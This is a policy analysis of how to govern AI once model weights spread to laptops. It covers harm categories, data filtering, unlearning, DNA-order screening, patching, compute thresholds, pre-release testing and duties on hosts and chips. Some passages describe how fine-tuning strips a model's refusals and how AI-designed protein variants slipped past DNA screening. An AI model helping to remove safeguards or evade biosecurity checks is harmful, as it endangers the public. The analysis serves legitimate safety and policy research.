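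If Beijing banned the export of open models, existing copies would keep working but gradually fall behind newer models. Sharma argues that China's power lies in other countries' dependence on the next release. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of weights they have obtained lawfully, along with the hardware to run them. Since most of the strongest open models are Chinese, a ban by Beijing would probably slow the spread of new abilities more than any rule Washington could make about publication.

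### What a laptop can do

Someone who runs a model privately doesn't depend on any supplier but is limited to the hardware they own. In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-20b, which needs only 16 GB of memory. The company said it performed about as well on common tests as o3-mini, a closed model released that January. Developers keep releasing small models, and in early December 2026 OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* listed a new one, Qwen4 35B A3B. Its name indicates 35 billion weights, which would take 17.5 GB at 4 bits each.

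A rough calculation from falling prices suggests that small models trail the best closed ones by one to three years. If so, a model running on a laptop in December 2026 can match the leading models from some point between late 2023 and late 2025. With a one-year lag, it would be close to the model that Chinese state hackers used in their September 2025 spying campaign. But a laptop might not be able to run such a campaign, because the hackers' model handled thousands of requests at busy times.

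| Harm | What a model on a home computer offers | What the person still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual images | Everything required | Photographs of the victim |
| Scam messages | Fluent text in many languages | Contact details and a way to collect the money |
| Breaking into a badly defended network | Help with individual steps | Skill, or a larger model that can join the steps together |
| Taking over an up-to-date browser | Probably little | Expert skill or one of the best closed models |
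| A biological weapon | Some of the knowledge | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill |

The first row describes something that is already happening. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic child abuse images.

Hacking is harder. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company, up from almost nothing 18 months earlier. None could finish it, however. They struggled to reverse-engineer programs and to manage several processes at once, and they were fairly easy to detect. Kimi K3 has since finished a similar attack once in ten attempts, but it is far too big to run on a laptop.

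### Leaving dangerous material out of training data

A developer can try to make a model safer to publish by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. For example, it can filter out documents about how to make viruses more harmful, so that the model never learns the details. Someone who later removes the model's refusals then gets little dangerous information from it.

The best evidence is a 2025 experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered documents related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about these threats, but just as well on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through up to 10,000 training steps (small adjustments to the weights) on 300 million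 tokens of text.

Casper and O'Brien, who both worked on that experiment, also led the review that sets out its limits. OpenAI tested filtering on gpt-oss and found it made little difference, perhaps because of how it chose the documents. Filtering seems to work better on whole areas of science than on narrow topics. It may not suit hacking at all, because a model that can't recognise an attack is not much use to a defender.

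The biggest gap is that a model can help with a subject it hasn't learned if it is given the information. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given a text containing the answer. Many people now run models that can search the web for such texts. Beginners usually search less well than experts, so a filtered model, which lacks knowledge of the subject, might often miss what it needs, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

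### Safeguards that resist removal

Other researchers have tried to protect a model after it has learned something dangerous. They train it to "unlearn" the material, or simulate attacks on it during training so that later attempts to restore the dangerous ability fail or ruin the model.

These methods have done poorly in independent tests. Casper and colleagues found that attackers could undo standard methods within dozens of training steps. Developers often claim that stronger defences withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attacked them, the best lasted only several hundred steps. The more durable defences also tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. These results run only to 2025, so newer methods may do better.

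Even a defence that survives thousands of steps of retraining may not be much of an obstacle, since that much retraining might take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding suitable training examples could be harder than paying for the computing, but nobody knows by how much. Developers also rarely test whether their models can be retrained for harmful uses. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported trying this before publication.

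### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus usually has to buy DNA, however they learned what to order. They send the sequence to a company that makes DNA. Before making it, the company can compare the sequence with those of known viruses and toxins, and check that the customer works for a real laboratory. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have agreed to do both, and the group says they represent about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

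In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and their colleagues published a test of whether AI could get round the screening. They used protein design tools to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins, all on a computer. The screening programs missed many. The programs' developers then released updates that caught, on average, 97% of the versions most likely to work. AI had weakened this defence, but the developers restored most of it without knowing or controlling which model an attacker might use.

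However, some companies do not screen orders, and others do it badly. With the FBI's knowledge, Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent the DNA. A 2024 US framework required screening only for purchases by federally funded researchers, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise it. Laboratories can also buy machines that make short pieces of DNA on site, so a screening rule has to cover those machines too.

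### Patching software faster

Once an organisation fixes a flaw, no model can use that flaw to get in. AI can speed up these fixes. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a competition in August 2025 in which automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, and fixed 43 of them. The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not known about.

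A fix protects only the people who install it. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws it studied in internet-facing devices, such as firewalls, within the year. Half of those fixes took more than 32 days. Google's security researchers found that, among flaws exploited in 2023, attackers took an average of only five days to start using one after its fix came out. Woodward and Rogoyski worry that AI may now find flaws faster than organisations can repair them, which would leave more known flaws open at any one time.

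### Punishing the harmful act

Criminal law can apply to what someone does with a model, whichever model they use and wherever they got it. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. It also gives websites 48 hours to remove such images after a victim complains. A teenager with a private image model can still make a fake, but has a reason not to share it, and the victim has a way to limit its spread.

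Some evidence suggests that enforcement can reduce computer crime. Collier and colleagues at Cambridge studied "booter" services, which knock websites offline for a small fee. In December 2018 the FBI shut down a group of these services and charged some of the people behind them. Attacks fell by about a third for at least ten weeks. Widely reported court cases had no consistent effect, which suggests that taking services away mattered more than the fear of prison. Enforcement would probably help less against an offender with a private copy of a model, because there is no service to take away.

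Few hackers are caught. The think tank Third Way estimated in 2018 that fewer than 1% of reported cyber incidents in the United States led to an arrest. Penalties do little against foreign state hackers or criminals whose own governments protect them. Punishment after a biological attack would come too late to prevent the harm.

### Is delay worth having?

Even if strong models eventually spread, defenders might benefit from having them first. Suppose a closed model can find software flaws six months before open models can. If the developer gives it to software makers straight away, they can fix many of those flaws before attackers have a similar model without safeguards. On this argument, the value of the delay depends on how much defenders fix during it.

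Developers have tried this before. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* traces staged releases back to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps to give people time to assess it. Anthropic's Project Glasswing fits the argument more closely because it gives defenders early access. Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before it released a model of that class to the public. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Anthropic's report that the preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

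Flaws must be fixed as well as found, and Verizon's figures give a rough idea of how much fixing a delay allows. If organisations fix 54% of flaws within a year, and half of those fixes take 32 days or less, a month's delay lets them close about 27% of the flaws, and a year's delay still leaves nearly half open. These figures cover one kind of device and predate the newest models, so they don't show how well Glasswing's members used their two months.

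The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows what can happen to organisations that do not use the time they have to install a fix. Microsoft had released a fix for the main supported versions of Windows two months earlier. The attack still disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England, many of which had not installed it.

Some defenders benefit from AI. IBM found in 2024 that companies that used AI and automation extensively in security lost on average about $2 million less per breach than companies that used neither. But companies that can afford these tools probably have better security in other ways too.

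The value of a delay also depends on which defenders get early access. RUSI complains that developers and governments choose them without common standards, and asks what published criteria they use and how those left out can appeal. A small hospital does not need access to Mythos to benefit from it, because Microsoft can use the model to fix flaws in Windows for everyone. But the hospital still has to install the update, and it may depend on old medical software that nobody maintains.

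## How should compute and model rules be designed if weights will spread?

A rule for AI models is only useful while it can still change what people do with them. Testing has to happen before a developer publishes the weights. Duties on hosts help while a model is too big for most people to run themselves. Once most people can run it, governments mostly have to deal with the harm. Many existing rules are based on how much computing went into training a model. This helps officials choose what to test, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is once people copy and adapt it.

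### Why training compute is a weak trigger

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers can estimate the number of operations before training starts, which makes it a convenient measure for regulators. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), useful thresholds are always a compromise between what officials worry about and what they can measure.

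Training compute is a much weaker basis for rules once a model's weights are released. Someone who downloads a model has done no training, so a rule about training gives them no duties. EU guidelines give the duties of a provider only to people who modify a model significantly, so they would not cover someone who removes its refusals using little compute. Even ordinary further training typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train the original model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A distilled model can also gain abilities from a much larger one whose training does not count towards its own total.

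Developers can also stay under a threshold on purpose. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) lists four ways, taken from Pistillo and Villalobos: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, enlarging a trained model, or using more computing on each answer. The last needs no extra training. Ansari suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers straight away might require only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. None of the EU, US and UK rules Ansari compared covers inference.

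The computing needed for a given ability also keeps falling. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better methods reduce it by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fall below the EU's threshold in seven months to just over two years. Experts who want an international limit already disagree on where to set it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which cap training, at levels ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

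Some dangerous systems fall far below these thresholds. Gupta and Reddie (2026) point out in *The LLM Mirage* that Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of weights, on small computers about 14 times less powerful than an Nvidia H200 chip. They argue that compute thresholds miss such systems while covering large models that pose little risk. But their best examples are military, and a drone-targeting program has little in common with a language model that can break into networks. The examples therefore do not show that compute is useless for choosing which language models to test.

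Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, still wants governments to be able to cap training, because inspectors could find a training run much more easily than copies of the model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A cap therefore makes sense for a government that wants to prevent a model from existing. But it would be far more intrusive than any current rule, since Barnett's plan includes monitoring data centres and limiting research that makes training more efficient. Ansari would use thresholds only as a first filter, which makes more sense if governments expect the models to exist anyway.

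### Ability, inference and the size of the developer

Testing what a model can do avoids most of these problems. The rules would cover a small model that can break into networks, as well as a distilled copy with the same skills. Gupta and Reddie want CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to run regularly updated tests, and they want officials to change the export thresholds when weaker hardware turns out to be enough. They accept that developers may tailor models to the tests, and that a central testing body could become a bottleneck and favour companies with good access to it.

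Open weights make testing harder, because people will also use versions that the testers never saw. Tse and colleagues recommend testing the most dangerous version that a well-resourced team could make, and setting a lower limit on ability than for a closed model. They also recommend asking how much the release adds to what people can already get. The answer depends on the comparison, so a testing rule would have to specify which one counts. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading US models averaged 76.2% on the browser attacks in the British and American test, while Kimi K3 scored 32%. K3 added little next to those models, but it was the most capable model at these attacks that anyone would be able to download.

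Officials could also count inference, the computing used to run a model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of performance, because developers can use more of it to make up for less training. Counting it could identify a company running thousands of agents at once, but would do little about a single intrusion, which needs far less computing. Nobody could count inference on private machines.

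A developer's size is easier to check. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed federal duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These criteria would spare startups and universities but could miss a small company that publishes a dangerous model. The EU can partly address this gap by designating smaller models individually, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Anthropic suggests later adding a threshold based on model ability and reviewing the criteria at least once a year.

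Officials can combine these measures. They could use training compute and company size to decide which developers to watch before a model is finished, and the model's tested abilities to decide what its developer must do. They would also need the power to designate models that these measures miss.

### Six proposals

The table compares the main proposals. The durations are rough and depend on open models continuing to catch up with closed ones within months.

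| Proposal | What it controls | How long it works | Main cost | Who could abuse it | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect unreleased weights | Closed models | Until a theft or a rival's release | Security staff and slower research | Developers who cite security to keep testers out | The thief keeps a copy |
| Test before release | Entry to a market | Until release for weights, longer for hosted models | Testers and delay | Large developers, or officials favouring domestic firms | A dangerous model comes out, perhaps for good |
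| Set up a legal process with graded remedies | What officials can order | Days to months per order | A well-staffed agency | Officials, though less easily than now | Orders lapse or come too late |
| Put duties on clouds and hosts | Rented and hosted use | While most users need a host | Customer checks and lost privacy | Governments that want users' records | Users move to other hosts or their own machines |
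| Verify hardware internationally | New AI chips | Years, but it starts slowly | New chip designs and inspections | Anyone able to restrict chips | Work moves to old or smuggled chips |
| Leave open models alone and punish harm | Harmful acts | Indefinitely | Victims suffer first | Prosecutors who choose targets selectively | The harm goes unpunished |

### Security and testing before release

Security for unreleased weights has wide support. CSIS compared nine state, European and voluntary frameworks and found security measures in all but one, an earlier proposal by Anthropic. Anthropic's June framework does include them, along with regular break-in tests. The best argument for security measures comes from AISI, which describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders.

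A rival's release can end that lead without any theft. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that controls can delay competitors but no longer determine who leads in AI. It notes that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year. This is a good reason not to expect a lasting lead, but weights are still worth guarding because a theft would end the lead even sooner.

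Testing could go further and block the release of a dangerous model. Just Security's article against banning Chinese models proposed that every capable model, open or closed, pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before entering the US market. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, wants an industry body to run the tests, like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would have CAISI license private auditors. Dario Amodei argued in a July post for Anthropic that testing should show whether open models are riskier, so nobody has to decide in advance.

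Critics including David Sacks say scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release theirs, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Exempting less capable models would reduce that risk, and Amodei has welcomed industry proposals to do so. But the exemption would not help a small company that builds a leading model.

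Open weights also weaken a test whose only penalty is exclusion from the US market, because a criminal can still download a model that failed. Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open models for the same reason, since criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The penalty might still influence commercial developers. Kimi K3's licence requires companies that host it as a service and have more than $20 million in annual revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, which suggests that Moonshot hopes to earn money from large hosts. Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to be effective, with China taking part.

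### Graded remedies instead of shutdowns

Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants Congress to create a review agency whose remedies match the problem:

- For a narrow jailbreak, the developer would have to fix it and monitor use.
- If a model gave attackers moderate help, the agency could narrow access and require more logging.
- If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, it could impose temporary restrictions.
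- An acute national security threat would lead to an emergency order and a classified review.

The agency would normally have 30 days to test a model before release. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a specific claim against the results it already held, and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency obtained independent confirmation and gave written reasons within 30 days. If Anthropic's account of the June 2026 bypass is right, this process would probably have led to a patch rather than a worldwide shutdown.

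Critics expect companies to capture such an agency or politicians to misuse it. Rasser replies that the existing system is worse, because the June order followed a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary, with no independent check. Fixed terms for the agency's leaders, competing evaluators and public funding would make capture harder. The agency would need far more staff and money than CAISI, which has about 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Rasser cites estimates of $84 million to $100 million a year for doing the job properly.

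Money would not make up for a weak law. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Great American AI Act the best federal attempt so far but says it doesn't make clear what happens if an auditor judges a company's precautions inadequate. A company might comply just by hiring an auditor and handing over its records. Because the draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years, Bullock thinks it would be harmful overall as written.

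Most of Rasser's remedies assume that the developer still controls the model, but the developer loses that control once the weights are public. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and derivatives. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state bills it compared. For an open-weight model, officials would have to direct most of their orders at whoever hosts it.

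### Duties on hosts and verified chips

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes how duties for companies that host models could develop. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, would first publish voluntary standards for measuring problems such as weak safeguards and hidden back doors. Cloud companies would adopt the standards to satisfy large customers, and government contracts could later make them binding. The Commerce Department could then bar American firms from hosting models that failed to meet them. It has used the same legal powers to ban a Russian company's antivirus software and to restrict Chinese technology in connected cars.

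Tse and colleagues also regard hosts and download platforms as the main means of control left after release. But the Just Security article acknowledges that a ban cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Monitoring inference also reduces privacy, because records of individual requests reveal much more about users than records of training runs do. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found commercial technology in use for 15 of them, but none was adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

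Gomes would instead put the controls on chips, which inspectors can count, under an international body partly modelled on the nuclear inspection agency, the IAEA. It would start with three rules for chips that can prove what they are running:

- Large training runs would produce a signed record.
- The most capable models could run only as registered copies.
- Chips would report at regular intervals and lose some functions if they missed a report.

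Operators who broke the rules would first have to fix the problem under closer monitoring. They could lose their certification for further violations, and in serious cases participating governments could restrict exports.

The main danger, as with chip tracking, is that governments could use this system against lawful users. Gomes would therefore require several parties to approve any restriction, much as activating a nuclear weapon requires more than one person's agreement. The rule on registered copies is also hard to reconcile with Gomes's wish to keep open weights available, because anyone may copy open weights. Without an exemption, the rule could end open release of the strongest models.

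Verified chips would also come too late for many models, because older chips will stay in use for years. Barnett adds that containing a catastrophically dangerous model would require monitoring even small groups of chips, which might be too difficult.

### Leaving open models alone

Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, opposes restrictions on open models and argues that companies providing access to a model can often prevent misuse most easily, because they see the accounts, payments and requests. Stout therefore wants closed developers to secure their own APIs, and wants complaints about unfair Chinese competition to be treated as ordinary trade disputes. Open models are also useful for defence, since few people could afford to protect every device with a $200-a-month subscription. This position has broad support in the industry. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*,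 counts 235 companies that signed the July letter in favour of open weights.

Amodei objects that attackers may sometimes move much faster than defenders. A capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, but producing and distributing a vaccine would take far longer. The objection is weaker for ordinary fraud, where each crime does limited damage and the police can act afterwards. Stout's argument also doesn't cover people who run private copies, because no company provides their access.

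### One model over two years

Suppose a developer publishes an open-weight model that usually completes a whole network intrusion by itself, six months after the best closed models gained this ability. Assume that it needs eight AI accelerators at release, and that two years later a model with the same ability runs on one workstation. If each accelerator has 288 GB of memory and the workstation has 96 GB, the memory needed falls 24-fold in two years, or nearly fivefold a year. That is slower than any of the annual price falls Epoch AI measured.

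| Proposal | At release | After six months | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect unreleased weights | Has helped keep the closed models' lead | Protects newer models only | Protects newer models only |
| Test before release | Most useful, if someone can delay the weights | Retests can guide hosts | Useful for new small models |
| Graded remedies | Can delay release or set conditions for hosts | Officials renew or end the orders | Few operators left to order |
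| Duties on hosts | Cover most users | Still cover most users, but not private copies | Cover people who prefer a hosted model |
| Verified hardware | Little effect, as most chips are old | Little effect | May cover new data centres, but not the workstation |
| Punish harm | Discourages some misuse | First prosecutions | Main legal control on private use |

Testing matters most at release, because the results can justify withholding the weights. Testers can work fast enough, as the British and American institutes did with K3, but those institutes had no power to delay its release. Officials can also be slow to use the results. CAISI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results sat in the Commerce Department for months, according to the same Just Security article, whose author was working at the State Department at the time.

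The developer could also release the model in stages, as Tse and colleagues say the Chinese company Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety tests. In this example, each month of staged access would add to the six months that defenders had already spent with the closed models.

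After six months, most users would still need a host or rented chips, so duties on hosts could be effective. But by then someone would probably have published a version with the refusals removed, and a rule that named only the original model would not cover it. Alibaba's Qwen models already have more than 200,000 derivatives, according to Just Security. A criminal group could also rent eight accelerators from a careless provider, which is far too few for the US rule on remote access to apply.

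Officials should review any restrictions on hosts at that point. If stronger open models are available, or software makers have fixed most of the flaws this one can exploit, the restrictions may hinder defenders more than attackers.

After two years, anyone with a suitable workstation could run the model privately. The small version might come from another developer and have been trained with too little compute to cross any threshold, so testing its abilities before release would still be worthwhile. Once people had copies, governments would have to rely mainly on criminal law and on defences such as patching.

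### Deadlines, reasons and appeals

Several proposals would make new powers expire. Under Rasser's, emergency orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and Congress would have to renew the agency itself. Gomes wants governments to reauthorise chip rules periodically. Anthropic suggests that emergency remedies end after a set period unless a court upholds them. These limits work well for hosted models, because officials can reimpose a restriction if it lapses too soon.

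The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework that would let developers release a model if CAISI did not finish testing it in time. Release by default is riskier for model weights than for a hosted model, which the developer can still withdraw. One solution would be to let the developer offer the model as a service after the deadline but withhold the weights until the test results are in. A court could order the weights' release if CAISI took too long.

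Companies also need to know what the tests are for. Rasser would make the agency publish unclassified findings. Gupta and Reddie want testers to disclose their test designs and overall results, withholding only narrow security details. Who runs the tests matters as much. Bullock warns that auditors who depend on AI companies for business will compete to cause them the least trouble, as could happen under a new Illinois law. Anthropic suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators to developers in the most important cases.

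The proposals differ on who has to go to court. Rasser's proposed agency could act first and defend its decision later. Under one of Anthropic's options, the agency would have to sue before imposing most remedies, which would be slower but protect developers better. Customers need a way to appeal too, but Anthropic's framework offers a fast appeal only to developers. Legion, a customer that sued over the June order, said that losing access to Anthropic's models was threatening its business.

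Limits on data get less attention. Rasser's remedies include "enhanced logging" but no limit on how long anyone may keep the logs. Anthropic would stop evaluators from keeping confidential information, but that mainly protects developers' secrets. Gomes proposes using proofs that show a chip followed the rules without revealing what it computed, though checking large training runs this way is still a research problem. A rule for hosts could at least set a date for deleting records and forbid using them in unrelated investigations.

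Governments would also have to decide which countries to work with. Rasser would have allies first recognise each other's security tests, then agree on common standards, and align export controls only in the long run. This approach would suit closed American models, which many allies already use, but it would do less about open weights, since most of the strongest open models are Chinese. Just Security therefore suggests inviting China to help build a neutral international testing agency. China's own approval process for models mainly checks for forbidden political content. Amodei thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on preventing biological weapons, because that would also be in China's interest.
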